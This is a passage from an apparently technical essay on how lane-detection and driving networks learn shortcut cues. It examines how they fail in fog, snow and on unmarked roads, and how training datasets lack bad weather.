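score = ½ |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%,

where y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, ȳ is the mean of the two, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Positions to the left count as positive. Suppose the driver was 0.4 metres off centre each time, and the network drove 0.3 metres left of centre in the first simulation and 0.1 metres left in the second. The score is then 25 per cent. The network's general lean to the left drops out, and only the part that follows the human driver counts.

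Networks trained to reproduce the human driver's path often scored above 50 per cent. The team then trained new networks on lane centres marked by hand. Human drivers drift around the centre more or less at random, so the distortion no longer indicated the right answer. The new networks scored below 5 per cent and drove very well on the road.

The test worked because it changed one cue and kept the road the same, but the team had to suspect that cue first. A saliency map might not have helped them. Bojarski and colleagues found the same fault with flat, synthetic images, where the network apparently used pixel-level traces that people cannot see.

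### Roads without visible lines

CULane, a standard test for lane detectors, includes roads where the lane lines are missing or not visible. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Spatial As Deep*, along with SCNN, the detector that later failed in simulated snow. They collected CULane's 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing and divided the test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones, including "no line". Where the markings were not visible, human annotators worked out the lanes from context.

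SCNN's F1 score, which combines the share of its predicted lanes that are right with the share of real lanes it finds, was 90.6 on normal roads and 43.4 on roads without lines. The other six methods in the comparison scored between 81.3 and 90.2 on normal roads, and each lost 48 to 50 points where the lines were missing. Better networks scored higher on both kinds of road, but the gap remained. LaneATT, introduced in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), had the highest overall F1 of the methods in its comparison, but an overall score can rise without any progress on unmarked roads.

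Reliance on paint does not account for the whole gap, because unmarked lanes are also harder to find. The strict scoring method draws the predicted and labelled lanes as strips 30 pixels wide and accepts the prediction only if their overlap exceeds half of the area they cover together. For two parallel strips d pixels apart, the ratio of overlap to combined area is (30 − d)/(30 + d), so the prediction must be within 10 pixels of the label in an image 1,640 pixels wide. Painted lines give the annotator and the network the same exact target. Without them, two careful people could easily place the lane more than 10 pixels apart, and a network that used all the available evidence could still score badly. The two categories also show different streets, which may differ in width, traffic and other respects.

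SCNN found some of the lanes that had no visible lines, perhaps by using kerbs and traffic, and perhaps also by drawing lanes where they usually are. It reported 1,990 lanes in the crossroad images, which contain none.

### Adding false lines

In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) left the road markings in place and added misleading patterns to the scene. They built 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 14 kinds of pattern, including tyre marks, strips of repaired tarmac, glare and shadows. A railing's shadow, for example, can leave bright stripes on the road that look like painted lines. The researchers trained five lane detectors on ordinary images and compared the detectors' scores on scenes with and without the patterns.

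On average, the patterns lowered accuracy by 5.4 points and F1 by 10.7. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points at the mildest of five severity levels and by 19.1 at the worst. Shadows reduced accuracy most, by 7.4 points, and damage to the road surface least, by 2.5. Reflections lowered F1 slightly more than shadows did (12.8 points against 12.4).

Glare and passing vehicles hide the paint, so a detector may fail because it has too little visible paint to detect. Shadows from railings leave the paint visible but add shapes that resemble it, so errors there are better evidence that the detector responds to anything that looks like a line. But the averages for shadows also include streetlights, fences and wires, so they do not isolate this effect.

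A small drop in a detector's score can still seriously affect steering. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on eight of the scenes. Road damage, which had affected the lane detectors least, made the car veer more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92.3 per cent of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall. Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, stopped the car in six of eight similar scenes.

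The researchers also tested LaneATT on 1,400 real photographs containing the same kinds of pattern. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points in shadow and by 7.5 points on damaged roads, so the effect also occurs outside the simulator.

### Testing the paint alone

Lane detectors probably rely heavily on paint and on things that look like it, but how heavily is hard to measure because none of these tests changes only the paint. The evidence is even weaker for end-to-end networks. PilotNet could drive on unmarked roads, and the best-documented shortcuts it learned involved fences and image distortions.

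To test directly whether a network relies on lane markings, researchers could erase the lines from images of a well-marked road and leave the kerb, verge and traffic unchanged. In a second version, they would keep the lines and erase the other edges of the road. They would also need a control in which they altered an equal area of plain tarmac, because a network may react to traces of the editing. They could avoid that problem by rendering the same road with and without paint in a simulator.

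They should also remove both cues together. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on the full picture, 0.85 without the paint and 0.85 without the road edges. It might seem to rely on neither. If it scores 0.10 with both removed, it can use either one when the other is missing, which is just what a car needs in snow. If it scores 0.40 without the paint and 0.85 without the edges, it depends mainly on the paint. (These scores are invented.)

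### A readable stand-in

Sometimes researchers can see only a network's outputs, for instance because the supplier keeps the rest private. They can then train a network that is easier to interpret on the same data and look for shortcuts in that one. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues tried this in *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), using A2D2, a collection of traffic scenes from Audi. The network under study, a ResNet-50, had to decide whether a picture contained a car, and it was right 97.5 per cent of the time.

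Their stand-in was a BagNet, which scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so researchers can see how much each patch contributed. It used patches of 17 by 17 pixels and was right 97.0 per cent of the time. The researchers took the patches that scored in the top 1 per cent for "car" and kept those with no pixels labelled as car in the dataset. Many showed vegetation or buildings. One showed rubbish bins and another showed a kerb, which would help a network find the road but doesn't indicate a car.

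They then copied each patch to 198 positions in its original picture, one at a time, and ran the ResNet-50 on the altered pictures. The share of pictures without cars that the network wrongly labelled "car" rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The network was most sensitive to patches at the bottom left, where oncoming cars usually appear, and hardly reacted to patches above street level.

Pasting a patch creates artificial edges, which could themselves change the network's output, so the researchers ran controls. On average, a shortcut patch changed the ResNet-50's output to "car" in 20.6 of the 198 positions, compared with 11.9 for a random patch without a car. Replacing the shortcut patch with its average colour reduced its count to 8.0, and shuffling its pixels reduced it to 5.3. The content of the patches clearly mattered, although random patches had more than half the effect of shortcut patches.

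The BagNet was much more susceptible than the ResNet-50 it stood in for. Its rate of wrong "car" answers rose from 37 to 65 per cent, so the ResNet-50 only partly shared its weaknesses. The ResNet-50 may also have shortcuts that a BagNet cannot reveal. A patch of 17 by 17 pixels is too small to contain a whole lane or the layout of a street, so this method is poorly suited to testing whether a network relies on either.

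### Construction cones and a turned car

Changing one cue at a time is much easier when the network receives a list of objects instead of a picture. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built such a planner for CARLA. It receives a simple road map and the positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, and predicts the car's path and speed. It learned by imitating a rule-based driving program. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes, it scored 92.4, a record for learned planners.

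The researchers then edited individual scenes. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if its own lane were blocked. It also swerved when the site was beside the road. When they removed the traffic cones but left the main warning sign in place, the planner did not react to the obstacle. It had learned a fixed response to cones, wherever they stood, instead of detecting whether something blocked the road.

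In another test, researchers rotated the car itself in four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle. Once they had turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, the network's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, despite the traffic. In the training data, the rule-based program pulled out to pass only when the road was clear, so a turned car signaled a clear road.

These tests are well controlled, but they test a planner that has perfect knowledge of the objects around it, in a simulator with little variety. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that the faults come mainly from the training data and would probably affect camera-based models trained in CARLA too. That seems likely, though a camera-based model might also learn other cues from the images.

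### Copying the last action

The planner received the speed limit but not the car's current speed. As the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 kilometres an hour, it planned to stop closer and closer to a pedestrian crossing the road, apparently because a higher limit usually meant a faster car and a longer braking distance. In preliminary experiments, giving the planner the current speed caused causal confusion, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit. Gerstenecker and colleagues say this agrees with earlier work, including a 2019 study by Codevilla and colleagues.

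In a 2019 paper on imitation learning, de Haan and colleagues described causal confusion, in which a network bases an action on something that merely accompanies it rather than on its cause. In driving, this often means copying the previous action. Suppose a recording at ten frames a second shows a car waiting for 30 seconds at a red light. The rule "if the car is standing still, stay still" gives the right action in 299 of the 300 frames and fails only when the light turns green. A network can therefore reach a low training loss without using the traffic light.

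A test on other recorded drives would miss the problem, because the human driver in the recording always moves off in the end and the next frames show a moving car. When the network controls the car itself, it may wait at the light for ever. The turned car is a similar case, in which the planner treated the result of an earlier decision as evidence that the decision was still safe. (Priming, one proposed cure, belongs with the penalties discussed later.)

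### Driving models that use language

Newer driving models often combine camera images with a language model and can answer questions about the scene. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested several of these, including LMDrive and Dolphins, on the LanEvil patterns. They used 1,596 short video clips and about 40,000 questions about such things as the lanes, other road users and the right action to take. A language model graded the answers, and the patterns lowered the grades by 2.0 per cent on average. Traffic that blocked the view lowered them most, by 3.5 per cent.

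These drops can't be compared directly with the lane detectors' loss of 10.7 points of F1, because the scores measure different things. A lane detector has to place a line within a few pixels, while an answer in words can stay acceptable even if the model has misjudged the lane. A model that makes little use of the picture would also lose little when the picture changes. Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions without any picture. DriveBench, a separate benchmark of 12 such models, includes tests with text alone.

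In one example from the 2026 benchmark, tyre marks misled a model called DriveLM about the lane markings. When the researchers added specially tuned text before the question, the model identified the markings correctly, given the same picture. This suggests that the picture already contained the necessary evidence, unless the added text made that answer more likely whatever the picture showed.

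## What fog and snow do to the image

Fog reduces the contrast of everything in a camera image, especially distant objects, so a cue fades gradually before it disappears. Snow on the ground can leave the rest of the image sharp, but it covers the road surface and adds new lines and edges.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter some of the light from a road marking away before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a pale veil called airlight over the scene. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, give the standard model of both effects:

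observed light = scene light × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera from a distance of d metres. The attenuation coefficient β is larger in thicker fog. As d grows, t approaches zero and every pixel approaches the brightness of the fog. The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that daylight illuminates it evenly, so it fits night driving badly. Researchers still use it, for example in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026).

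Meteorologists describe fog by its meteorological optical range (MOR), which the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* defines as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5 per cent of its original strength. Setting t to 0.05 in the equation gives MOR = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Fog by definition has an MOR below one kilometre, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility* defines the 5 per cent threshold as the contrast at which an observer is assumed to just recognise a black object against the horizon. Other proposed thresholds range from below 1 per cent to 20 per cent. Because the MOR is a convention based on human vision, a camera may record usable differences beyond that distance or lose them sooner.

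*SynFog* (2024), a dataset of simulated fog, pairs a coefficient of 0.02 with an MOR of 150 metres, which is dense fog under China's national standard. The transmission, t, is then e^(−0.6), or 55 per cent, at 30 metres and e^(−2), or 14 per cent, at 100 metres. A marking and the tarmac beside it are equally far away, so the fog adds the same airlight to both, and the difference between them is the original difference multiplied by t. The marking's contrast therefore falls to the same percentages at those distances.

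Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, in proportion to the light it receives. The marking has a true brightness of 130, the tarmac 30 and the fog 220. (These values are invented.)

| Distance | Marking | Tarmac | Difference | Difference ÷ tarmac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 130 | 30 | 100 | 3.33 |
| 30 m | 171 | 116 | 55 | 0.47 |
| 100 m | 208 | 194 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 150 m | 216 | 211 | 5 | 0.02 |

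The last column shows contrast relative to the background, which is how meteorologists define contrast. It falls much faster than the plain difference because fog also brightens the tarmac. Fog doesn't brighten the background of a black object seen against the horizon sky, because that sky is already as bright as the fog. In this example, the marking's contrast falls to the 5 per cent threshold at about 115 metres, although the official visibility is 150 metres.

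### Which cues fade first

At any given distance, fog reduces all differences in brightness by the same proportion, so the weakest are the first to be lost in the camera's noise. A kerb that differs from the road by 20 brightness levels in clear air differs by 11 at 30 metres and by less than 3 at 100. As fog thickens, paint stays visible longer than the kerb beside it, which is the reverse of what happens in snow. But a nearby kerb can stay visible as long as distant paint, and the shape of the road far ahead disappears before either.

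Colour fades too, because airlight shifts every colour towards that of the fog. A network that depends on the border between green verge and grey tarmac therefore loses much of the colour difference as well as the brightness difference.

Small objects also become invisible at shorter distances than large ones, so the WMO advises observers to judge visibility by objects that appear at least half a degree wide. A painted line 15 centimetres wide appears narrower than that beyond about 17 metres, though its length makes it easier to find than a dot of the same width.

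A network can fail well before these differences disappear. The filters in its early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, and training on clear pictures can leave them responding only to large ones. A filter that responds only to differences of at least 40 levels, for example, would help the network avoid reacting to cracks and stains on a clear day. In the fog described above, it would stop responding to the paint at 46 metres. The camera can record a difference of one level, and the paint still differs from the tarmac by 14 levels at 100 metres. Real networks combine many filters and usually rescale the signals between layers, but a common form of rescaling uses averages fixed during training, so it does not adapt to a foggy picture.

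Software that knew the distances and the density of the fog could restore the image by subtracting the airlight (light the fog scatters into the camera) and dividing by t (the fraction of the road's light that gets through). Dividing by t also multiplies the camera's noise, by about 7 at 100 metres and 20 at 150. If the noise is 2 levels, the restored difference of 100 levels between paint and tarmac would have to be detected against noise of about 15 levels at 100 metres and 40 at 150. Averaging along the lane line would help, but at some distance no method will find the line.

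The closest experimental parallel is from snow, where the camera-based detectors that Gamerdinger and colleagues tested found white roadside posts only after winter training.

### What snow hides

Fog lets some of the light from the paint reach the camera, but a thick layer of snow blocks practically all of it, so enhancing the contrast cannot recover a snow-covered line. Patchy snow leaves some paint exposed, but white lines are hard to distinguish from the snow around them, as Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021) note in *Camera-Based Lane Detection*. They also ask whether yellow markings could help automated driving in snow.

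Snow also softens or buries the kerb, and the road and pavement become one white surface. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, trained and tested the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ separately in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They found that its scores for road and for pavement were both lowest in snow, and put this down to how similar the two look under snow cover. The boundary was probably harder to see. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because the network had trained on snowy pictures.

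Falling snow is a separate problem from snow on the ground. A flake close to the camera can cover many pixels, while distant flakes merge into a pale haze. The fog equation describes this haze only roughly, and WMO advises more care with the MOR when snow reduces visibility. Flakes can also hide thin objects. When Gamerdinger and colleagues added simulated snowfall to roads under heavy snow, the lane accuracy of one post-based method fell from 0.73 to 0.09, even after winter training. In light snow cover it stayed at 0.57, so flakes alone do not explain the drop. Because flakes move, a network that combines several frames may recover what they hide in a single frame.

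Snow can also block the lens or the windscreen in front of it. Hyundai's owner's manual page *Lane Keeping Assist malfunction and limitations* says that the system works properly again once the driver removes the snow. It also says that the system may not work properly even if no warning message appears.

### What snow adds

Tyres press dark strips into the snow, and ploughs leave long ridges beside the lane. Brine that road crews spray before a storm can dry into pale stripes. All of these tend to run along the road like painted lines, so a network that has learned to detect long, thin, high-contrast shapes will find many.

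In *Analyzing Performance Effects of Neural Networks Applied to Lane Recognition* (2022), Ortegon-Sarmiento, Kelouwani and colleagues adapted six image networks to predict lane lines, using pictures of American roads in good or average weather. They tested the networks on 100 pictures per condition, taken from a car at a university in Quebec. In snow, the networks confused the real lane lines with false ones formed by snow and ice. The predicted points often still followed the general shape of the lane, even when they were far from the correct position.

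Average accuracy at night was 14 per cent on snowy roads and 49 per cent on ordinary roads. This comparison is fairer than the daytime one because the researchers took both sets of night pictures with their own camera, whereas their clear daytime pictures came from the American collection. But the snow also covered the real lines, so the false lines account for only part of the drop in accuracy.

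Checking candidate lines before accepting them does not necessarily solve this. The method in *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking under Different Challenging Environmental Conditions* (2022) has a separate verification stage, but it still failed where snow or tunnel edges formed lines that looked like lane lines.

*Tire Track Identification* proposes using the same tyre tracks to find the drivable part of the road when snow hides the lane lines. A network can reasonably treat the pair of tracks as a guide to where earlier cars drove, but drivers in snow do not always keep to the marked lane. If the network instead mistakes the edge of a track for a lane boundary, it will steer to the wrong place.

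### Three causes of failure

When a lane-finding network fails in fog or snow, at least one of these has happened:

- Unused evidence: the cue it relies on has gone or become too faint for it, and it does not use other evidence that remains in the picture. An example is a network that loses the lane when snow covers the paint, although the roadside posts are in view.
- A look-alike: something resembling the usual cue has taken its place, and the network follows that instead. A ploughed ridge in place of an edge line would do this.
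- Missing evidence: the camera has received nothing from which anyone could work out the lane, perhaps because slush covers the lens.

When a network fails to use evidence that is in the image, or mistakes something else for a lane marking, the failure is a shortcut failure, because a better rule could have found the lane in the same image. If fog or snow has hidden all evidence of the lane, the cause is not a shortcut, and the car needs another sensor, such as radar, or has to detect that its view is blocked and slow down.

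Carmakers' manuals mix these causes together. Kia's *Limitations of Lane Keeping Assist* lists snow-covered markings alongside other markings and road edges that look like lane markings. Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* includes low contrast between the lines and the road, bad weather, and shadows parallel to the lines. This is reasonable for drivers, who have to take over in every case, but engineers need to know which fault to repair.

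A network can also fail for more than one reason in the same picture. In fog, the lane 30 metres ahead may be faint but recoverable while the lane at 200 metres is gone. The tests below therefore work best on parts of a picture.

### Asking people to label the same picture

One test is whether a person can mark the lane correctly using only the network's picture. Sakaridis and colleagues built a version of this test into their dataset of 4,006 pictures from Switzerland, which cover fog, snow, rain and night in roughly equal numbers. Annotators first labelled each picture without any other information and left blank any pixel they were unsure of. They then completed or corrected the labels using a clear-weather picture of the same place and the video around the original frame. The dataset marks a pixel "invalid" if its label changed between the two stages, meaning that people could not tell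 clearly from the original picture what was there. In one snowy example, annotators recognised an area in the lower right as road only after seeing the clear picture.

The researchers used these masks to estimate how much a network could gain from knowing which parts of a picture are unreadable. Their usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over classes such as road and car. After training on snow, DeepLabv3+ scored 70.5 out of 100 in snow. Giving it credit for flagging exactly the invalid pixels raised the score to 72.0. In fog, the same credit raised the score from 68.7 to 73.1. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to be in areas people could read, though the masks cover all kinds of objects, not just lanes.

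A failure by the annotators is weaker evidence than a success. They had instructions to be conservative, so they probably left some pixels blank that they could have guessed correctly. A network might also use small differences in brightness that people overlook, so stretching the contrast before showing people the picture would make the test fairer. A correct label can also mislead if the annotator knows the street or assumes a lane of the usual width.

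### Retraining the same network

The other test is to retrain the same network on bad-weather pictures, as Gamerdinger and colleagues did with SCNN, and see whether its performance recovers on new ones. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on clear-weather pictures from another collection, it scored 42.0 in snow. After training on snow, it scored 70.5.

Not all of that gain came from learning about snow. The same network scored 59.1 in snow after training only on the foggy pictures, and 63.5 after training only on the rainy ones. Those pictures presumably helped because they came from the same camera and country as the snowy test pictures and gave the network some practice with poor visibility. Only the last 7 points clearly required snow in the training data. A retraining test should therefore include a second network trained on clear pictures from the same camera and the same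 kind of roads.

A retrained network can also score well by learning where lanes usually are, which was possible on the simulated roads because they had a fixed two-lane layout. Testing the network on roads with other widths and numbers of lanes would reveal this, as would covering the road and its surroundings with a grey patch. If the network still puts the lane in the right place with the patch there, it is not getting the position from the image.

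Human labelling and retraining can both rule out missing evidence, but neither shows whether the network failed to use the evidence or responded to something that looks like a lane marking, since people can label the picture and retraining can help in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers have to edit the picture. If they remove a ridge of ploughed snow and the predicted lane moves from the ridge to its proper place, the ridge caused the error. If the network still finds no lane after the ridge is removed, although people can see where the lane runs, the network is failing to use the evidence that remains.

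## Weather missing from training data, and the measured loss

Developers need labelled pictures of snow to retrain a network on it, but the best-known driving datasets contain few or none. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues left heavy rain and snow out of the Cityscapes dataset because they believed such weather needed specialised methods and datasets (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). They filmed in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn.

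### What the datasets contain

*Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports that KITTI, a German dataset from 2012, contains only clear weather, and that neither nuScenes nor Waymo Open had any sequences with snow. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) lists the same gaps, though nuScenes and Waymo Open include rain and night. To get more variety for *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) gathered 100,000 videos from tens of thousands of drivers, mainly in the United States, and tagged a frame from each with its weather and time of day.

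Other teams set out to record winter driving. Pitropov and colleagues drove 20 kilometres around Waterloo, Ontario, on three days in 2018 and 2019. Burnett and colleagues repeated one route in Toronto for a year, and *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to nine routes. The table also includes the Swiss dataset ACDC, from Sakaridis and colleagues, and the simulated dataset SnowyLane.

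| Dataset | Labelled part | Bad weather and darkness in the labelled part |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 15,000 frames, object boxes | None |
| Cityscapes | 25,000 images, pixel labels (5,000 of them fine) | None, by design |
| nuScenes | 40,000 frames, object boxes | Rain and night, no snow |
| Waymo Open | 230,000 frames, object boxes | Rain and night, no snow |
| BDD100K, object boxes | 100,000 images | Several kinds of weather; about 40% at night |
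| BDD100K, pixel labels | 10,000 images | 23 fog, 213 rain, 765 snow, 345 night |
| ACDC | 4,006 images, pixel labels | 1,000 fog, 1,000 rain, 1,000 snow, 1,006 night |
| Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions | 7,000 frames, object boxes | Winter only: 57 of 75 drives on snow-covered roads |
| Boreas | 7,111 frames, object boxes | None: sunny days only |
| Boreas Road Trip | Car positions for 60 drives | Snow on two of the nine routes, including a snowstorm |
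| SnowyLane | 80,000 simulated frames, lanes | 60,000 snow, in three depths |

Boreas includes drives through rain and falling snow, but only its sunny drives have object boxes, which explains its row in the table. Without boxes, the snowy recordings can't be used directly to train a detector to recognize cars in snow. They are still useful for testing how well a car can work out its position, which was their main purpose.

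The pixel-label counts for BDD100K come from Sakaridis and colleagues, who went through all 10,000 images by hand. Yu and colleagues describe these images as a random sample of their videos, but only 345 are night scenes. A random sample would contain about 4,000, based on the share in the object-detection set, so something in the selection must have removed most of them. The weather tags also have errors. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows pictures tagged as rainy that were taken in clear or cloudy weather, and its test used only rainy pictures that people had checked. Anyone who wants to know how much bad weather a training set contains probably has to look at the pictures.

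Some newer datasets still lack fog or snow. A survey, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), lists OmniHD-Scenes as covering rain and night but not fog or snow, and MSU-4S as covering snow but not fog. The DENSE dataset does cover fog, rain and snow, with 13,770 labelled samples from Germany and the Nordic countries, according to *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time* (2024).

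Adding a snowy dataset to a clear one can create a new shortcut. If every clear picture comes from Karlsruhe and every snowy one from Waterloo, the camera and the streets always change with the weather. A network could then learn one rule for each camera instead of one rule that works in both kinds of weather. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a small dataset that avoids much of this problem, because the same five-camera car recorded each of four kinds of route in fog, rain, snow and three kinds of difficult light.

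### A condition that never appears

Training minimises the average loss over the training pictures. If none of those pictures shows snow, two networks that give the same answers on all of them have the same loss, so minimising it does not favour either one, even if one finds the lane in snow and the other steers off the road.

The earlier model with two weights makes this concrete. Suppose snow hides both the paint and the road edge but leaves a third cue, a snowbank. The snowbank input x₃ equals y in snow and zero on clear roads. Each training step adds ηs·y·x₃ to its weight, w₃, and on a clear road that is zero, so w₃ never moves from its starting value. Networks start from random weights, so w₃ is as likely to be negative as positive. With the other cues gone, half of all networks trained this way would put the lane on the wrong side of the car. (Weight decay, a common addition to training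 that shrinks the weights, would bring w₃ close to zero, and the model would have almost nothing to go on.)

Real networks do better than this because a snowy street still has cars, buildings and sky, and much of what the network learned about them in clear weather still applies. But how well this learning carries over is largely a matter of luck. Even mild changes affect the score. Cordts and colleagues found that a network trained on 500 Cityscapes images scored 3.8 points higher on pictures from the end of the year than on the whole test set, apparently because autumn clouds soften the light.

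### Half a per cent of the pictures

A few snowy pictures help only slightly. Suppose snow appears in 0.5 per cent of the training pictures and all three weights start from zero. The snowbank weight, w₃, now grows in the right direction, but at first 200 times more slowly than if every picture contained a snowbank. When the margin on clear roads reaches 5, w₃ is only about 0.02, and the model assigns the right answer in snow a probability of 50.6 per cent. With the same stray noise in the marking input as in the earlier example, it would be right about 51 per cent of the time.

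Longer training would help here, because the model keeps making errors on snow and learning from them. But reaching 90 per cent confidence in snow would take more than 200 times as many steps as on clear roads, even without the noise. Developers usually stop training when the score on held-out pictures stops improving, and that score hardly depends on snow.

Suppose a network is wrong on 2 per cent of clear pictures and 60 per cent of snowy ones. Its average error is

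0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 60% = 2.29%.

If the developers cut the error in snow from 60 to 10 per cent, the average error falls by only 0.25 points, to 2.04 per cent. A developer who chose by the average would instead pick a rival network that fails on 60 per cent of snowy pictures but only 1.7 per cent of clear ones, because its average error is 1.99 per cent.

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, the network makes 229 mistakes before the improvement and 204 after it. Chance alone shifts totals like these by about 15 from one test set to another, so the improvement is easy to miss. Yet among the 50 snowy pictures the mistakes fall from 30 to 5, which nobody could miss. Scoring each condition separately costs almost nothing once the pictures have reliable tags. (Worst-group training, covered in a later section, builds this separate score into the training itself.)

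Foggy images make up 0.23 per cent of BDD100K's pixel-labelled images. If they are spread evenly, the 1,000 validation images include two or three of them, which is too few to measure how well a network performs in fog. Snow is much more common, at 7.65 per cent.

### ACDC: the same streets in clear and bad weather

Sakaridis and colleagues published ACDC in 2021 to provide enough pictures of each condition for training and testing. They drove through Swiss towns and along highways and country roads in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They then drove the same routes on clear days and used GPS to match each bad-weather frame with a clear one. They divided the pictures by location so that no street appears in both the training and test sets. Each condition has 400 training pictures, about 100 for validation and 500 for testing.

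Annotators used the clear pictures mainly in the second stage of labelling, described earlier, to fill in what they couldn't recognise in bad weather. If they had left every unreadable area blank, scoring would have excluded the parts of each picture where a network is most likely to fail. Labelling took 3.3 hours per picture on average, compared with about an hour and a half for Cityscapes.

To measure the effect of training data, the researchers trained separate copies of DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes and on each ACDC condition. The table gives their mIoU scores out of 100. The middle column shows the best score among the copies trained on the *other* three ACDC conditions.

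| Test condition | Trained on clear weather (Cityscapes) | Trained on another ACDC condition | Trained on the same condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 65.2 (rain) | 68.7 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 69.3 (snow) | 73.5 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 63.5 (rain) | 70.5 |
| Night | 25.0 | 46.0 (rain) | 59.2 |

Training on the condition being tested raised the score by 23 to 34 points, but training on the most helpful of the other three conditions gave about 20 of those points for every test condition. The shared camera and country may explain part of that 20-point gain, but probably not all of it, because the copy trained on night pictures gained only 7.6 points in snow and 5.6 in rain. The further gain from training on the condition being tested varied much more, from 3.5 points in fog and 4.2 in rain to 7.0 in snow and 13.2 at night.

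A clear-weather score on the same Swiss streets would help separate these causes, but researchers couldn't compute one from the 2021 release because, as *BTSeg* (2023) notes, the original labels cover only the bad-weather pictures.

### How much of the loss training recovers

Sakaridis and colleagues also tested HRNet, the strongest of the networks they trained on ACDC. The version trained only on Cityscapes, where the weather is clear, scored 80.4 on that dataset but 35.1 in ACDC's snow, a loss of 45.3 points. A version trained on all four ACDC conditions scored 76.3 in snow, recovering 41.2 of those points, or 91 per cent. The recovery was 92 per cent in rain, 86 per cent in fog and 75 per cent at night.

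These percentages are too high as estimates for weather alone, because the camera and country also changed. But they show that most of the loss could be recovered, since the images contained evidence that a network of the same design could learn to use.

Adding ACDC to the training data also didn't make the network worse in clear weather. HRNet trained on both Cityscapes and ACDC scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, slightly higher than when trained on Cityscapes alone, and 74.8 on ACDC, almost the same as when trained on ACDC alone. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain why the version trained only on clear weather did so badly in snow.

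When trained only on the clear-weather images of Cityscapes, HRNet did worse on ACDC than three older designs with the same training. It scored 35.3 over all conditions, against 43.7 for RefineNet. HRNet was well ahead once both had been trained on ACDC, so a developer who compared them only at that point would have chosen the network that did worse without bad-weather training. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet had enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes.

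DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 38.0 over all conditions after clear-weather training, 47.1 after training with 100 labelled ACDC pictures, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. The first 100 pictures, which took about 330 hours to label, therefore produced more than half of the total gain. The researchers also tried eight methods that adapt a network to bad weather using unlabelled pictures. Six lowered its score, and the best reached 45.7, below the 47.1 achieved with 100 labelled pictures.

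BDD100K reports a less encouraging result for darkness. Yu and colleagues trained one object detector on 30,000 daytime pictures and another on 30,000 taken at other times. Both sets came from the same pool of drivers, so differences in camera and country should matter much less than in ACDC. The daytime detector had an average precision (a score out of 100 for finding objects) of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times. The detector trained on the darker pictures scored 25.3 on them, recovering only 1.7 of the 7 points lost. A detector trained on a mixed set of the same size scored 26.0 on the darker pictures and only about a point below the daytime detector by day. Most of the gap therefore remained even with darker pictures in the training set, probably because objects are harder to find in the dark.

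Detecting objects and labelling pixels are different tasks, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, much of the 75 per cent recovery at night in ACDC probably came from the change of camera and streets.

All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier. Large pretrained models such as DINOv2, described earlier, seem to use a wider range of cues, so one trained only on clear streets would probably score well above 42 in snow. Bad-weather training would then have a smaller gap to close, but the same rare-condition arithmetic would still apply to whatever gap remained.

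### A lane test in which only the weather changes

For SnowyLane, Gamerdinger and colleagues used a simulator to render 20,000 frames in summer and 20,000 at each of three depths of snow, half of them with roadside posts. They kept the virtual camera and the two-lane layout the same, so the fall in SCNN's score from 0.92 in summer to 0.04 in heavy snow must come from the change of season.

Training on snow brought SCNN back to 0.75, so by the same calculation as for ACDC, it recovered 0.71 of the 0.88 it had lost, or 81 per cent. HRNet recovered 91 per cent in snow, but on a different task. The 81 per cent probably overstates what a car would gain, given the fixed road layout and the low three-dimensional score mentioned earlier.

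Three-quarters of the simulated dataset is snow, which is useful for an experiment but far from the mix of weather a car encounters in a year. A network trained directly on it might rely too much on snowbanks or posts and too little on painted road markings.

Recordings from real roads show a similar loss in related tasks. Lisus and colleagues tested methods that estimate a car's movement and position, and many leading ones did much worse on the harder routes than in simple surroundings. Those routes include tunnels, open farmland and long motorways as well as snow, so the result is about unfamiliar roads in general more than winter.

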